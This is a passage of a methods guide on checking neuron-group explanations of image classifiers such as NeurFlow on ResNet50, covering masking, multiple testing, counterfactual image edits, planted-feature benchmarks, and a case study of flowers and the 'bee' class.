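The code may mask the wrong activations. Huang found that an existing program set part of an attention block's output to zero after the block had mixed the heads. Its estimates of which heads mattered had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common. The same mistake is possible in a classifier if the code masks channels after a later convolution has mixed them. Before trusting a result, a researcher should check that the intended activations are zero and that the others in the layer have not changed.

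### How many groups the researchers tried

NeurFlow finds groups in many layers and for many classes, so a researcher has many chances to find a striking result. If 20 groups have no real effect and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

A researcher who compares a group with $B$ random sets, $k$ of which do at least as much damage, can calculate a *p-value*:

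$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

The p-value estimates how often a random set of neurons would do as well as the group. With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. That is just below the usual threshold of 0.05 for testing one group, but too high for testing several, which requires a stricter threshold.

The Holm correction adjusts the significance threshold for the number of tests. If the researcher tests 16 groups, the smallest p-value must be no higher than 0.05/16, the next no higher than 0.05/15, and so on until one fails. Passing the first step requires at least 319 random sets. *Calibrated concept profiles* used 320 for its 16 constructs, and the 8 that beat every random set at the end of training also passed this correction. In ResNet50's last block, extra random sets take almost no computation because the researcher can calculate each drop without running the classifier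 again.

If the researcher chooses the group with the largest measured drop, that drop also tends to overstate the group's true effect. Suppose that masking each of 20 groups really lowers the logit by 1 point, but each measurement is typically off by 0.5. The largest of the 20 measured drops will average about 1.9 points, nearly twice the true value. The researcher can correct this by measuring the chosen group again on new photographs.

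Researchers also choose which examples to publish. Cao and colleagues say they chose three classes for their comparison with NeuCEPT "without cherry-picking", but they use the same three classes to illustrate other parts of their paper. Their masking test on 50 random classes is less open to selection. For galleries and top logit-drop images, a researcher could use a random number generator to pick the groups to print and put the rest in an appendix. The researcher should also report how many groups they tested and how many failed each control.

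Writing down predictions before running a test makes it harder to explain away a failure. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 versions of the fly model would respond to a stationary pattern of light and dark as real flies do. Only three did so for each of the pattern's two orientations, and none did so for both. Dhawan reported the failed prediction along with the successful ones, although no outside body had recorded the predictions in advance.

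## Removing the feature from the image

Masking neurons changes the classifier but not the photograph. If a researcher masks a group of neurons thought to stand for petals and the "bee" logit falls, either the petals or the green blur behind them could have activated the group, since both are still in the picture. Comparing photographs with and without petals helps only a little, because the two sets will usually differ in other ways too.

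The link claim therefore needs a second experiment that changes the photograph, not the classifier. The researcher edits out the petals, runs the classifier on both versions and checks whether the group's activation falls. If it doesn't, the group was not responding to the petals. If it does, the researcher checks whether the "bee" logit falls too.

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines the effect of a feature $C$ on a classifier's output $f$ as

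$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=0)\big]$$

This is the average output on images $I$ with the feature, minus the average on images without it. The "do" means someone added or removed the feature, instead of collecting photographs that happened to have or lack it.

### Removing a named object

In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) name units using a language model and an image generator. The language model proposes a concept, the generator makes images of it, and the unit's activation on those images guides the next proposal. To check some of the names, they used an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, to remove the named object from photographs that strongly activated the unit. The units came from the last layer before the logits in a ResNet50 trained to recognise scenes.

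The main evidence comes from three units. Removing a volcano from the picture brought the activation of the "volcano" unit close to zero, and removing a steam train did the same for the "steam train" unit. Altering or removing a barometer reduced the activation of a third unit. Zaigrajew and colleagues also show edits that went wrong. The editor failed to remove the object from two photographs for one unit and from one photograph for another. In yet another unit, one of six edits raised the activation. Some edited images also had a different resolution from the originals, which may itself have lowered activations.

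They give no average over units, so the examples show that the test can work but not how often names pass it. They also say someone still has to inspect the edits. That person should not see the activations first, or they may reject an edit as "incomplete" just because the unit stayed active.

LINE's test measures activations rather than logits, but in this layer the drop in a unit's activation determines how much the unit's contribution to each logit changes.

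Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, measured the output on a larger scale. They paired 41 concepts with ImageNet classes, such as stripes with "zebra", and had GPT-Image-1 remove the concepts from about 2,100 photographs. For four classifiers, they recorded how much the class's probability fell and how much the concept's importance score fell, calculating the score from activations in late layers. The two decreases had a rank correlation of 0.656. This would be expected if the concepts affect the output through those late-layer activations, but an edit that spoils the whole picture could also lower both the probability and the score.

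### Images that raise or lower one unit

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) starts from a real photograph and adjusts the inputs of an image generator to produce a new image that raises or lowers one unit's activation as much as possible. A penalty on changes to the main object keeps it mostly intact, so the background changes instead.

Raising the activation of one unit linked to the class "fiddler crab" made the sandy background more prominent, and lowering it removed the sand. A "prairie chicken" unit had the same effect on dry grass. The animals hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in the class changed a lot. Augustin and colleagues also varied weighted combinations of units. Raising the combination for "great white shark" on pictures of a fireboat and an alligator altered the water, and the classifier then predicted "great white shark" although the boat and the alligator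 were still visible. Varying the combination for "cabbage butterfly" changed the flowers.

The evidence about confidence consists of individual examples. The numerical test covers eight units and measures only where in the image the activation comes from. For four units that an earlier study had linked to backgrounds, 77% to 86% of the activation came from outside the main object, compared with 31% to 50% for four units linked to the object. The penalty raises these shares for all eight units, as Augustin and colleagues acknowledge, but it doesn't obviously explain the gap between the two groups.

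DiG-IN is better at suggesting a name for a feature than at testing one. The generator had no instruction to remove sand, so the result can reveal a feature that the researcher had not considered. But the colour and lighting may change along with the sand, and a person has to decide what to call the difference. Part of the change in confidence is also automatic, because these units feed directly into the logits. A researcher could use DiG-IN to find a candidate name, then test it by removing the named feature from new photographs.

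### Combining the edit with masking

Even if removing the petals lowers both the group's activation and the "bee" logit, the logit may have fallen because of other units. To find out, the researcher runs the classifier four times for each photograph: with the petals present or removed, and with the group intact or masked. The part of the petals' effect that depends on the group is

$$\big(z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{removed}}\big) - \big(z^{\text{masked}}_{\text{present}} - z^{\text{masked}}_{\text{removed}}\big)$$

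where $z$ is the "bee" logit. The table shows four possible results, with invented numbers. The activation column gives the group's activation before and after the edit.

| What is happening | Activation | Intact, petals | Intact, no petals | Masked, petals | Masked, no petals | Effect that depends on the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petals act through the group | 11 → 2 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
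| Petals act through other units | 15 → 15 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Petals have no effect | 15 → 15 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Group is unused or has a backup | 11 → 2 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 0 |

When petals act through the group, removing them from the image causes a 2-point drop if the group is intact but only a 0.2-point drop if the group is masked. This pattern supports the link claim.

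Removing the petals causes a 2-point drop whether or not the group is masked, the pattern expected if the petals act through other units. The group could be responding to the green blur instead. A researcher who ran the two tests separately would see only a 3-point drop from masking the group and a 2-point drop from removing the petals, and might mistakenly conclude that the group stands for petals.

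If removing the petals does not change the "bee" logit, the logit depends on the group but not on the feature the group is named after. In the last row, the group responds to petals, but masking the group does not change the logit. Either the classifier does not use the group for "bee", or other units carry the same information.

A fifth run can separate these two explanations. The researcher runs the classifier on the photograph without petals, but gives the group the activations it had when the petals were present. If the classifier doesn't use the group, the logit stays at 7. If the group has a full backup, the logit returns to 9, because either set of units is enough on its own.

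Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, analyse the general problem. A *mediator* is a component through which an input affects an output, such as the petal group here. They compare two ways of measuring its effect:

- Give the component its original activations while the rest of the network processes the edited input, and record how far the output recovers.
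- Give the component its activations from the edited input while the rest processes the original, and record how far the output falls.

With a full backup, restoring the group's activations recovers 2 points, but replacing them loses none. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the difference an *interaction* and prove that it is zero if later layers only add up the contributions. Otherwise, it tends to be smaller when the edit changes fewer activations, which is a reason to change as little of the photograph as possible. They tested this on language models, not image classifiers. The two methods ranked components almost identically when the two inputs differed by a single word (a correlation of 0.996), but the correlation fell as low as 0.10 when the inputs differed more.

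For a group in ResNet50's last block, later layers only add up contributions to the logit, so the researcher can skip the masked runs. To get the effect through the group, the researcher multiplies each unit's fall in activation by its weight and adds up the results. The total is the same whatever replacement value the masked runs would have used.

This holds for logits but not for probabilities. Suppose the petals act through other units, as in the table, and the only competing class always has a logit of 5. Removing the petals lowers the probability of "bee" by 10 percentage points with the group intact (from 98% to 88%) and by 46 with the group masked (from 73% to 27%). The petals' effect on the probability seems to depend on the group, even though removing them lowers the logit by 2 in both cases.

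### Edits that change more than the feature

An image-editing model used to remove petals may also sharpen the background or redraw the bee. In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) tested classifiers on edited photographs and found changes they had not requested. When they changed "woman" to "lifeguard" in a caption, for example, the model also altered the person's apparent gender and made them muscular. Fifteen people rated 50 of the edited images, giving an average of 4.5 out of 5 for making only relevant changes and 3.7 for making the requested change successfully.

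Researchers can check for stray changes by marking the feature's outline and comparing the two versions of the image inside and outside it. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) does this automatically and requires enough change inside the outline and little outside. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) reports an average difference of 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it across 480 image pairs.

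Neither check covers what the editor puts in the feature's place. If the editor replaces petals with leaves, the "bee" logit may fall because the petals are gone or because the leaves lower it. The researcher can try several replacements and see whether the result holds. Removing something else of about the same size, such as a leaf, shows how much any removal changes the logit.

### Edited images that are unusual for the classifier

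Crude edits can change a prediction because the classifier's training data contained nothing like them. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) report that greying out irregular pieces of a photograph of a freight car lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still there.

They also removed the birds from 1,000 photographs in several ways and counted how often a classifier still gave the right species:

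| What replaced the bird | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| A blurred version of the bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Realistic background from an image generator | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blurring and greying out leave the bird's outline visible, so a group of neurons that stays active may be responding to the outline. Noise gives the lowest accuracy, but it may also disrupt the classifier in other ways, so the lower accuracy doesn't make it the best edit. Filling the area with realistic background reduces both problems.

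Even a realistic edit can leave traces that affect the classifier. Researchers can measure this effect by passing the photograph through the editor without changing its content. Prabhu and colleagues found that ResNet50 classified 79.86% of photographs correctly both before and after such a reconstruction, compared with 74.01% after real edits. Accuracy can stay the same even when the logits change, so it is better to compare the logits and the group's activations directly. *PRISM* (2025) reports that reconstructing medical images left a classifier's logits almost unchanged.

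The traces left by editing are sometimes large enough to matter. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports a test on 500 images with Qwen-Image-Edit that measured how far a vision-language model's answer probabilities moved, on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the editor to preserve the image moved them by 0.035 on average, while removing an object moved them by about 0.096. Removal clearly had its own effect, but the editor alone produced a shift more than a third as large. Researchers should therefore compare the edited photograph with a reconstruction from the same editor at the same resolution, as well as with the original.

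### Features with no clean edit

Some features are too much a part of the object to remove separately. Astolfi and colleagues tried to remove the "sphericity" and the "plastic" from a golf ball with their image editor. Without its round shape, it is hardly a golf ball any more, so we can learn little about roundness as a separate feature from a fall in the class probability.

Image editors can also fail at unusual edits. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) reports an attempt to add beards to photographs of women, a rare combination in the training data. One method added unconvincing beards, and another mostly left the faces unchanged. If an editor leaves some petals around a bee, the group will stay active and its name will seem wrong because the edit failed. People who have not seen the classifier's results should therefore check that the feature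 is gone, and the researcher should report how many edits the checkers rejected.

When a feature cannot be removed, a researcher can sometimes change it instead. For example, recolouring pink petals white tests whether the colour matters. If pink petals activate the group but white ones do not, "pink petals" is a better name than "petals", although the researcher would still need to try other pink objects to rule out "pink". The researcher can also add petals to photographs that lack them, which is the more useful edit for units that respond to a feature's absence.

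## Trying the checks on classifiers whose concepts are known

A feature is easy to remove cleanly from photographs if the researcher added it. Suppose a researcher pastes a small yellow star onto most of the training photographs of bees. A classifier trained on them will probably treat the star as evidence for "bee", and the researcher can confirm this by pasting the star onto photographs of trucks and counting how many the classifier labels "bee". The researcher then runs the whole procedure, from choosing units to masking groups, and checks whether it identifies a "yellow star" group.

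Repeating this with many classifiers gives two numbers. The *hit rate* is how often the procedure finds a planted feature that the classifier relies on. The *false-alarm rate* is how often it reports a planted feature that the classifier ignores. Researchers need both, because a procedure that reported every visible feature would have a perfect hit rate.

### Digits inside an even-or-odd classifier

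Vu and colleagues tested NeuCEPT, their method for selecting informative units, by planting knowledge in a network instead of using a visible mark. In *prior-knowledge training*, a network first learns a detailed task, such as recognising the ten handwritten digits. They copy its weights into a second network with only two outputs, which then learns to tell even digits from odd ones. The second network should still work partly by recognising individual digits. A control network learns the even-or-odd task without first learning the detailed one.

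| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | MNIST, 60,000 images | CIFAR-10, 50,000 images |
| Network | LeNet, about 61,000 weights | VGG11, about 3 million weights |
| First task | Ten digits | Ten kinds of animal and object |
| Second task | Even or odd | Animal or object |
| Mechanisms expected | 5 for even, 5 for odd | 6 for animal, 4 for object |
| Test accuracy | At least 98% | At least 91% |

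During the second task, all of LeNet's weights could change. In VGG11, Vu and colleagues froze everything up to the sixth convolutional layer so the network would keep more of what it had learned.

They then selected 10 units in a layer of LeNet, or 30 or 100 in a layer of VGG11, and clustered the images of one class by their activations on those units. If the network handles each even digit separately, each cluster of "even" images should contain a single digit. The score measures how far the clusters fall short of this:

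$$\text{entropy} = \sum_c \sum_y p(y,c)\, \log_2 \frac{1}{p(y \mid c)}$$

Here $p(y,c)$ is the share of all images that have digit $y$ and fall in cluster $c$, and $p(y \mid c)$ is the share of images in cluster $c$ that have digit $y$. If the five even digits are equally common, the entropy is 0 bits when each cluster holds only one digit and 2.32 bits when the clusters are unrelated to the digits. If one cluster holds the 0s and 6s and the other holds the 2s, 4s and 8s, the entropy is 1.35 bits.

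On MNIST, the entropy for NeuCEPT's units was lowest with five clusters, which Vu and colleagues take to match the five digits in each class. On CIFAR-10, no number of clusters stood out as clearly, and they suggest that VGG11 may have many more mechanisms than they expected. NeuCEPT also consistently gave lower entropy for the prepared networks than for the controls. For some of the four other selection methods, which included integrated gradients, this difference was close to zero at certain layers.

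The entropy's low point at five clusters is weak evidence for five mechanisms. With agglomerative clustering, moving from five clusters to six splits one cluster and leaves the others unchanged, so the entropy at six would be at least as low.

The comparison with the control is more informative, although the control probably also represents individual digits to some extent, since the even digits have no shape in common. Vu and colleagues checked this by training linear classifiers on the activations of two LeNets. Classifiers for even and odd did about equally well on both networks, but classifiers for the ten digits did clearly better on the prepared one. The prepared network therefore holds more information about individual digits, but it may not use all of it to decide between even and odd.

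The test also clusters images, not units, so it cannot show whether a method like NeurFlow puts the right units together.

### A feature the user does not suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a visible mark to the training images of one class, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a classifier relied on the mark, they added it to images that the classifier had placed in other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the marked class, they called the classifier "spurious". They called a classifier "normal" only if fewer than 10% switched, for every mark and class.

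The heatmaps tested here show which pixels matter to a prediction. The table gives the similarity between each heatmap and the position of the tag. Values above 0.75 count as high, and unrelated images score almost zero.

| Heatmap method | Hands, tag used | Hands, tag ignored | Dogs, tag used | Dogs, tag ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
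| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the classifier did not use it as when it did, and on dogs the plain gradient highlighted the tag more strongly when the classifier did not use it. The "used" columns alone would make the heatmaps look successful.

Another method, TCAV, scores how much a class depends on a concept the researcher supplies. It revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues tested for them by name, but not reliance on the blur. This suggests that it may be hard to notice when a "petal" group really responds to the soft blur behind the flowers.

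Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. They warned only one group about possible spurious marks. Participants who weren't warned did not clearly reject the spurious classifiers, whichever type of explanation they saw. Among those who were warned, only the people who saw TCAV scores clearly rejected them, with a median rating of 2. The warning also lowered the TCAV group's median for the normal classifier, from 4 to 3. The gap between the normal and spurious classifiers was one point with or without the warning, so the lower rating for the spurious classifiers may partly reflect general suspicion.

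*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure to argue that some explanations may still reveal marks the user does not suspect. Like some of the participants, someone who looks at a NeurFlow gallery usually has no warning about such marks.

### Recovering planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve *triggers* in a ResNet50, each of which made the network predict an unrelated class. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face, and four were styles applied to the whole image, such as wood grain. The other four were ordinary objects. For example, they relabelled some training photographs containing a fork as "cicada".

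They then used nine methods to generate images meant to reveal each trigger. One thousand people, in ten separate groups, tried to pick the right trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No method raised the average success rate above 50%, and none worked for the styles.

One of their tests resembles NeurFlow's first steps. They doubled the activation of each unit in the penultimate layer, chose the ten units that raised the target class's logit most, and made a synthetic image for each. In ResNet50, doubling $a_k$ adds $w_{c,k}\,a_k$ to the logit, the same amount that masking the unit removes. The selection therefore ranks units by the average logit drop from masking them, much as NeurFlow does in the last block.

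Images of these ten units helped participants less than images made for the class's own output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that this was because patterns across several units usually represent a trigger, and because some of the ten images showed irrelevant features. The first explanation would be a reason to group units. The choice of photographs may also have mattered, because they ranked the units on validation photographs, which would not normally contain the planted patches. Units that respond mainly to a patch would therefore have been nearly inactive and missed the top ten.

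Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, limited false alarms in their test. They compared the images that explain a network with those of 12 normally trained ResNet50s. A method counted as detecting a fault only if it scored the faulty network as more unusual than all 12. A thirteenth normal network scored the same way would have about a 1 in 13 chance of ranking highest.

The hit rate depended heavily on the type of fault. Integrated gradients detected all four networks trained with the class number printed on some or all of their images, but only one of six with hidden triggers. Caricatures, which are synthetic images of what a layer responds to, detected all six with triggers but only one of the four with printed numbers. No method detected the three networks trained without one of the classes. So a method's hit rate on one type of planted feature may not predict its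 hit rate on another well.

### Newer benchmarks

There appears to be no published test of this kind for neuron groups like NeurFlow's. The closest recent work, *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), looks for directions instead of groups. It used a classifier that predicted "rook" whenever a watermark was present. When the method learned six directions without labels, one of them located the watermark with an IoU of 0.85. To measure a hit rate, researchers would need to test many such classifiers and fix the number of directions in advance.

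*Archetypal SAE* used twelve sets of collages, each image made of four known objects such as gems, and checked whether an autoencoder learned a separate feature for each object. Its own method recovered the objects more accurately than standard autoencoders. This tests whether features detect the objects, but not whether a classifier uses them, because no prediction depended on the objects.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces 130 models with known habits, such as recognising birds more readily on beaches. An AI agent investigated each model by generating and editing images. In a further test on models that relied on two features, the agent identified both in 80% of models that required them together, but in only 20% of models where either was enough. Li and colleagues suggest that it stopped looking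 after finding one. The benchmark cannot test neuron groups, because no units inside a single network learned the habit. Each model combines an object detector with a separate attribute detector that lowers the score when the attribute is missing.

The rule for counting a hit can change the result. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) tested a method that proposes verbal descriptions of shortcuts. In one setting, under strict scoring, the method confirmed every true shortcut in one of three datasets with each of three random seeds. Under lenient scoring, it did so in two datasets with one seed and in all three with the other two. The strict rule had rejected answers such as "watermarks" because they were plural.

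### Whether planted features are too easy

Planted features are often simpler and more strongly tied to a class than the features a network learns on its own. Casper and colleagues' patches caused the intended mistake 92% to 98% of the time, but their ordinary objects did so only 31% to 43% of the time. They acknowledge that finding planted triggers may be much easier than finding real faults. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) cites earlier work proposing that networks may prefer an easily extracted feature to one that predicts the class better. A bright patch with a fixed shape is very easy to extract.

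This makes failures more informative than successes, which is why Denain and Steinhardt designed their tests to be easy. A method that cannot find a bright patch is unlikely to find petals, but one that finds the patch may still miss petals.

Researchers can make the test harder by weakening the link between feature and class. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) did this by varying the share of dog training images that had an added patch from 0% to 95%. As the share rose, the network misclassified more ships that had the patch, and the paper's method pointed to the patch more often. Researchers can also plant more complex rules. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026), each class depends on combinations of 16 visual patterns, and every rule requires four of the patterns to be absent. Galleries of top-activating images would be especially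 likely to miss those four.

A planted feature may also affect several layers in different ways. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shallow layers mostly contribute by encoding the shortcut, while deep layers mostly contribute by forgetting the features that should matter. A test that examines only the last block could therefore miss part of the mechanism.

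Natural shortcuts that other researchers have documented offer a more realistic test. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined seven ImageNet classes with such shortcuts and found the misleading feature in the network's internal circuits for all seven. But the researchers knew which classes had shortcuts and chose images that contained them, so the result does not show how often the method would find an unsuspected one.

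Natural shortcuts also make false alarms hard to count. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how networks develop weaknesses that nobody planted, for example by associating cows with grass. If a procedure reports "grass" in a supposedly clean network, it may be right. Researchers can count false alarms reliably only for features whose effect they have measured.

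### A calibration study for neuron groups

A study of NeurFlow could use ten networks with six pairs of planted features in each. One feature in each pair, such as a yellow star, appears mainly in the training images of one class. The other, such as a blurred background, appears equally often in every class, so it doesn't help the network identify that class. The researcher would then add each feature separately to new photographs and keep only the pairs in which the network clearly relies on the first feature and not the second.

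The two features always appear together in the probe images for the class, as petals and green blur often do. The procedure has 60 chances to find a used feature and 60 to report an unused one by mistake. The researcher has to fix every setting in advance, including the number of groups and the rule for matching captions to features. The people or models that write and judge the captions must not be told what was planted.

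The table shows invented results. Each row counts the features that passed that step and all the earlier ones.

| Step | Used features (60) | Unused companions (60) |
|---|---|---|
| A group's gallery shows the feature | 54 | 54 |
| The caption names the feature | 50 | 30 |
| Masking the group lowers the logit more than masking a matched group | 48 | 28 |
| Removing the feature lowers the logit through the group | 46 | 2 |

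After masking, the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 47%. Masking removes few false alarms because a group with the caption "blurred background" may respond to the star instead, which the classifier does use. Removing the blur while leaving the star shows that the caption is wrong. This last step reduces the false-alarm rate to 3% but the hit rate only to 77%.

With 60 features, a measured hit rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 88%. The uncertainty is larger than this interval suggests, because features planted in the same network are not independent. The researcher should report results separately for each type of feature and for strong and weak links to the class, along with the number of groups per class. The study also needs groups of random units as a baseline.

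Researchers can also use planted features to test the grouping directly. They can compare the units' responses to the same photographs with and without the star to find which units respond to it, then report what share of those units the group contains and what share of the group responds to the star.

The probability that a reported concept is correct depends on the two rates and on the fraction of candidate features the classifier really uses. If it uses one in ten, about 16% of reported features would be correct with the rates after masking, and about 72% with the rates after the last step.

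## A published case step by step: flowers and the class "bee"

The claim that ResNet50 recognises bees partly by flowers comes from two studies of different classifiers. Kim and colleagues used automatic captions to show that flowers are associated with wrong "bee" labels. Cao and colleagues then looked for units that might explain such mistakes and masked those units.

### Captions of misclassified ants

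The method of Kim and colleagues, Bias-to-Text, starts with the photographs of one class that a classifier gets wrong. A captioning model describes each photograph, and a program extracts up to 20 keywords from the captions. To check whether a keyword $a$ fits the mistakes better than the correct answers, they calculate

$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, \mathcal{D}_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, \mathcal{D}_{\text{correct}})$$

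One term is the average CLIP similarity between the keyword and the photographs of that class that the classifier got wrong, and the other is the same average for the photographs it got right. "Insect" should fit both sets of ant photographs about equally well and score near zero. In a test on photographs of waterbirds, this score correlated at −0.95 with a measure of the classifier's accuracy, so keywords with high scores marked photographs that the classifier often got wrong.

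The ant example used ImageNet's training photographs, about 1,300 per class. The classifier chose the class whose written description best matched the photograph. It was right on 60.56% of ImageNet but only 30.0% of ants. The table shows some of the keywords for its mistakes on ants.

| Keyword | Accuracy on matching ants | Score |
|---|---|---|
| bee | 12.9% | 0.99 |
| flowers | 14.7% | 1.08 |
| black | 18.1% | 0.10 |
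| tree | 19.1% | 0.86 |
| flower | 20.9% | 1.03 |
| leaf | 27.3% | 0.32 |

Ants with flowers were clearly harder for this classifier, and Kim and colleagues report that it mistook them for bees. But the scores are modest compared with the 7.01 that "swings" scored for photographs of horizontal bars, which the classifier confused with swings. The accuracies also count every kind of mistake, so they don't show what share of the ants on flowers the classifier labelled "bee".

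Some of these "mistakes" may be correct predictions. Kim and colleagues found photographs labelled "fly" in ImageNet that show bees, including one with the caption "a bee on a yellow flower". If some photographs labelled "ant" also show bees, flowers would correlate with the supposed errors without causing any of them. The low accuracy for the keyword "bee" fits this explanation, but it could also occur if the captioning model confuses ants with bees.

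The captioning model, the score and the classifier all build on CLIP, so they may share a tendency to associate flowers with bees. Kim and colleagues warn that the captioning and scoring models may be biased and leave the final judgement to people. They also tried other captioning models on faces and birds, and the main keywords were the same.

The earlier result used the keyword "flower" and a version of CLIP whose image network has the ResNet-50 design. Cao and colleagues instead describe it as a bias of "the pretrained ResNet50" towards flower petals. The ResNet50 they masked learned from ImageNet's labels, whereas CLIP learned from images paired with text, so their result is a new finding about a second classifier. If both findings hold, the most likely common cause is that people photograph bees on flowers more often than they photograph ants on flowers.

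### Three groups in the last block

Cao and colleagues ran NeurFlow on the class "bee" and looked at layer4.2, the last block of ResNet50. The only target unit after this block is the "bee" logit, and NeurFlow keeps 16 units per target, so the block's groups together contain at most 16 of its 2,048 units. Cao and colleagues show three groups, named "pink petals", "green background" and "bee".

They then examined false positives, photographs the classifier wrongly labelled "bee". They cut each one into crops and scored every crop on each group, using the geometric mean of the activations of the group's five most central units. A crop counted as showing the group's feature if its score passed a threshold set for that group. Most of the false positives scored high on petals and green background.

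Next, they masked the groups. The probabilities changed drastically and the classifier no longer predicted "bee", whereas masking random units made a negligible difference. Finally, for each group, they found the images on which masking it lowered the "bee" logit most. They report that these images contained the feature the group was named after.

They go beyond captions because captions can show that a feature accompanies mistakes, but not that it causes them. Photographs of ants on flowers may differ from other ant photographs in other ways, such as the lighting or the ant's size in the picture. Masking leaves the photograph unchanged and alters only the chosen units, so any change in the prediction must come from those units.

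Cao and colleagues also say that the green background resembles leaves, and they present it as a bias that the earlier study had not mentioned. But Kim and colleagues list "tree" and "leaf" among the keywords for ants, although the evidence for "leaf" is weak.

### Do the groups detect petals and green backgrounds?

The galleries support the claim that the images within a group look alike. The three groups have visibly different images, and NeurFlow separated petals from green backgrounds even though the two often appear in the same photograph. However, the people who judged the likeness by eye knew how the groups were formed, and clustering makes some likeness inevitable.

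The detection claim has much less support. The text reports that "most" false positives scored high but gives no count, and there were probably few of them. NeurFlow's probe set of about 2,500 patches implies roughly 42 photographs labelled "bee". The standard PyTorch ResNet50 that Kim and colleagues used in other experiments was right 76.15% of the time. If its "bee" labels are about as reliable as the rest, around 10 of the 42 are false positives.

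NeurFlow probably also used those photographs to form the groups, because its patches include some from images the classifier got wrong. If the false positives came from the same collection, some of their patches may be in the petal gallery, so their high petal scores would be unsurprising.

Scoring many crops per photograph also makes a high score more likely. NeurFlow's usual cropping gives 59 crops per photograph. If 2% of unrelated crops passed the threshold, independently of one another, about 70% of photographs would have at least one passing crop. The true figure would be lower because overlapping crops tend to pass or fail together. To interpret "most", a reader needs to know what share of correctly labelled bees also score high for petals. If that share is similar, the score doesn't help explain the mistakes.

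### Does the classifier use the groups?

Masking gives good evidence that the classifier used these units when it labelled the false positives "bee", because no later layer can compensate for the missing units.

The loss of the "bee" label is less impressive than it sounds, because a wrong prediction often has only a narrow lead. If $D_c(G)$ is the drop in the logit of class $c$ when the researcher masks group $G$, then another class $r$ overtakes "bee" when

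$$D_{\text{bee}}(G) - D_r(G) > z_{\text{bee}} - z_r$$

The table gives an invented example of a photograph of an ant on a pink flower.

| Class | Logit | Contribution of petal group | Logit after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| bee | 9.0 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| ant | 8.4 | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| daisy | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Masking changes the prediction from "bee" to "ant", the correct class. But "bee" led by only 0.6 points, so masking any group that added even slightly more than that to "bee" and nothing to "ant" would have had the same effect. On a clear photograph of a bee, where "bee" led by 6 points, masking the petal group would leave the prediction unchanged.

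Researchers also need to report which class replaced "bee" in each photograph, because the new label can be wrong too. If the photograph had shown a daisy with no insect and the logits had been the same, masking the petals would have changed the prediction from "bee" to another wrong class. A petal group could easily add more to "daisy" than to "bee", so masking it could lower the "daisy" logit more.

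Random units are a weak control for units chosen for their influence. The "bee" group in the same block would have been a better control. On a false positive with no bee in the image, masking the "bee" group should have much less effect than masking the petal group.

### Do petals cause the mistakes?

Cao and colleagues support each group's name with the images whose logit drops most when the group is masked. They reason that masking a petal group should lower the logit most for images with petals. In the last block, however, the largest drops necessarily occur in images that activate the group's heavily weighted units, so the check cannot distinguish petals from anything else that activates those units.

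The images are not independent of the gallery either. One set consists of the patches that NeurFlow used to form the groups. The other consists of ImageNet's 50 validation photographs of bees, and most of the ones the classifier labelled correctly had already supplied patches. A group that responded to something else in these photographs would probably also pass.

The rival explanation is plausible because most of the false positives scored high on both petals and green background. The photographs alone therefore cannot show which feature caused the mistakes, or whether both did. Masking each group of units shows that both groups contribute, but not what each responds to.

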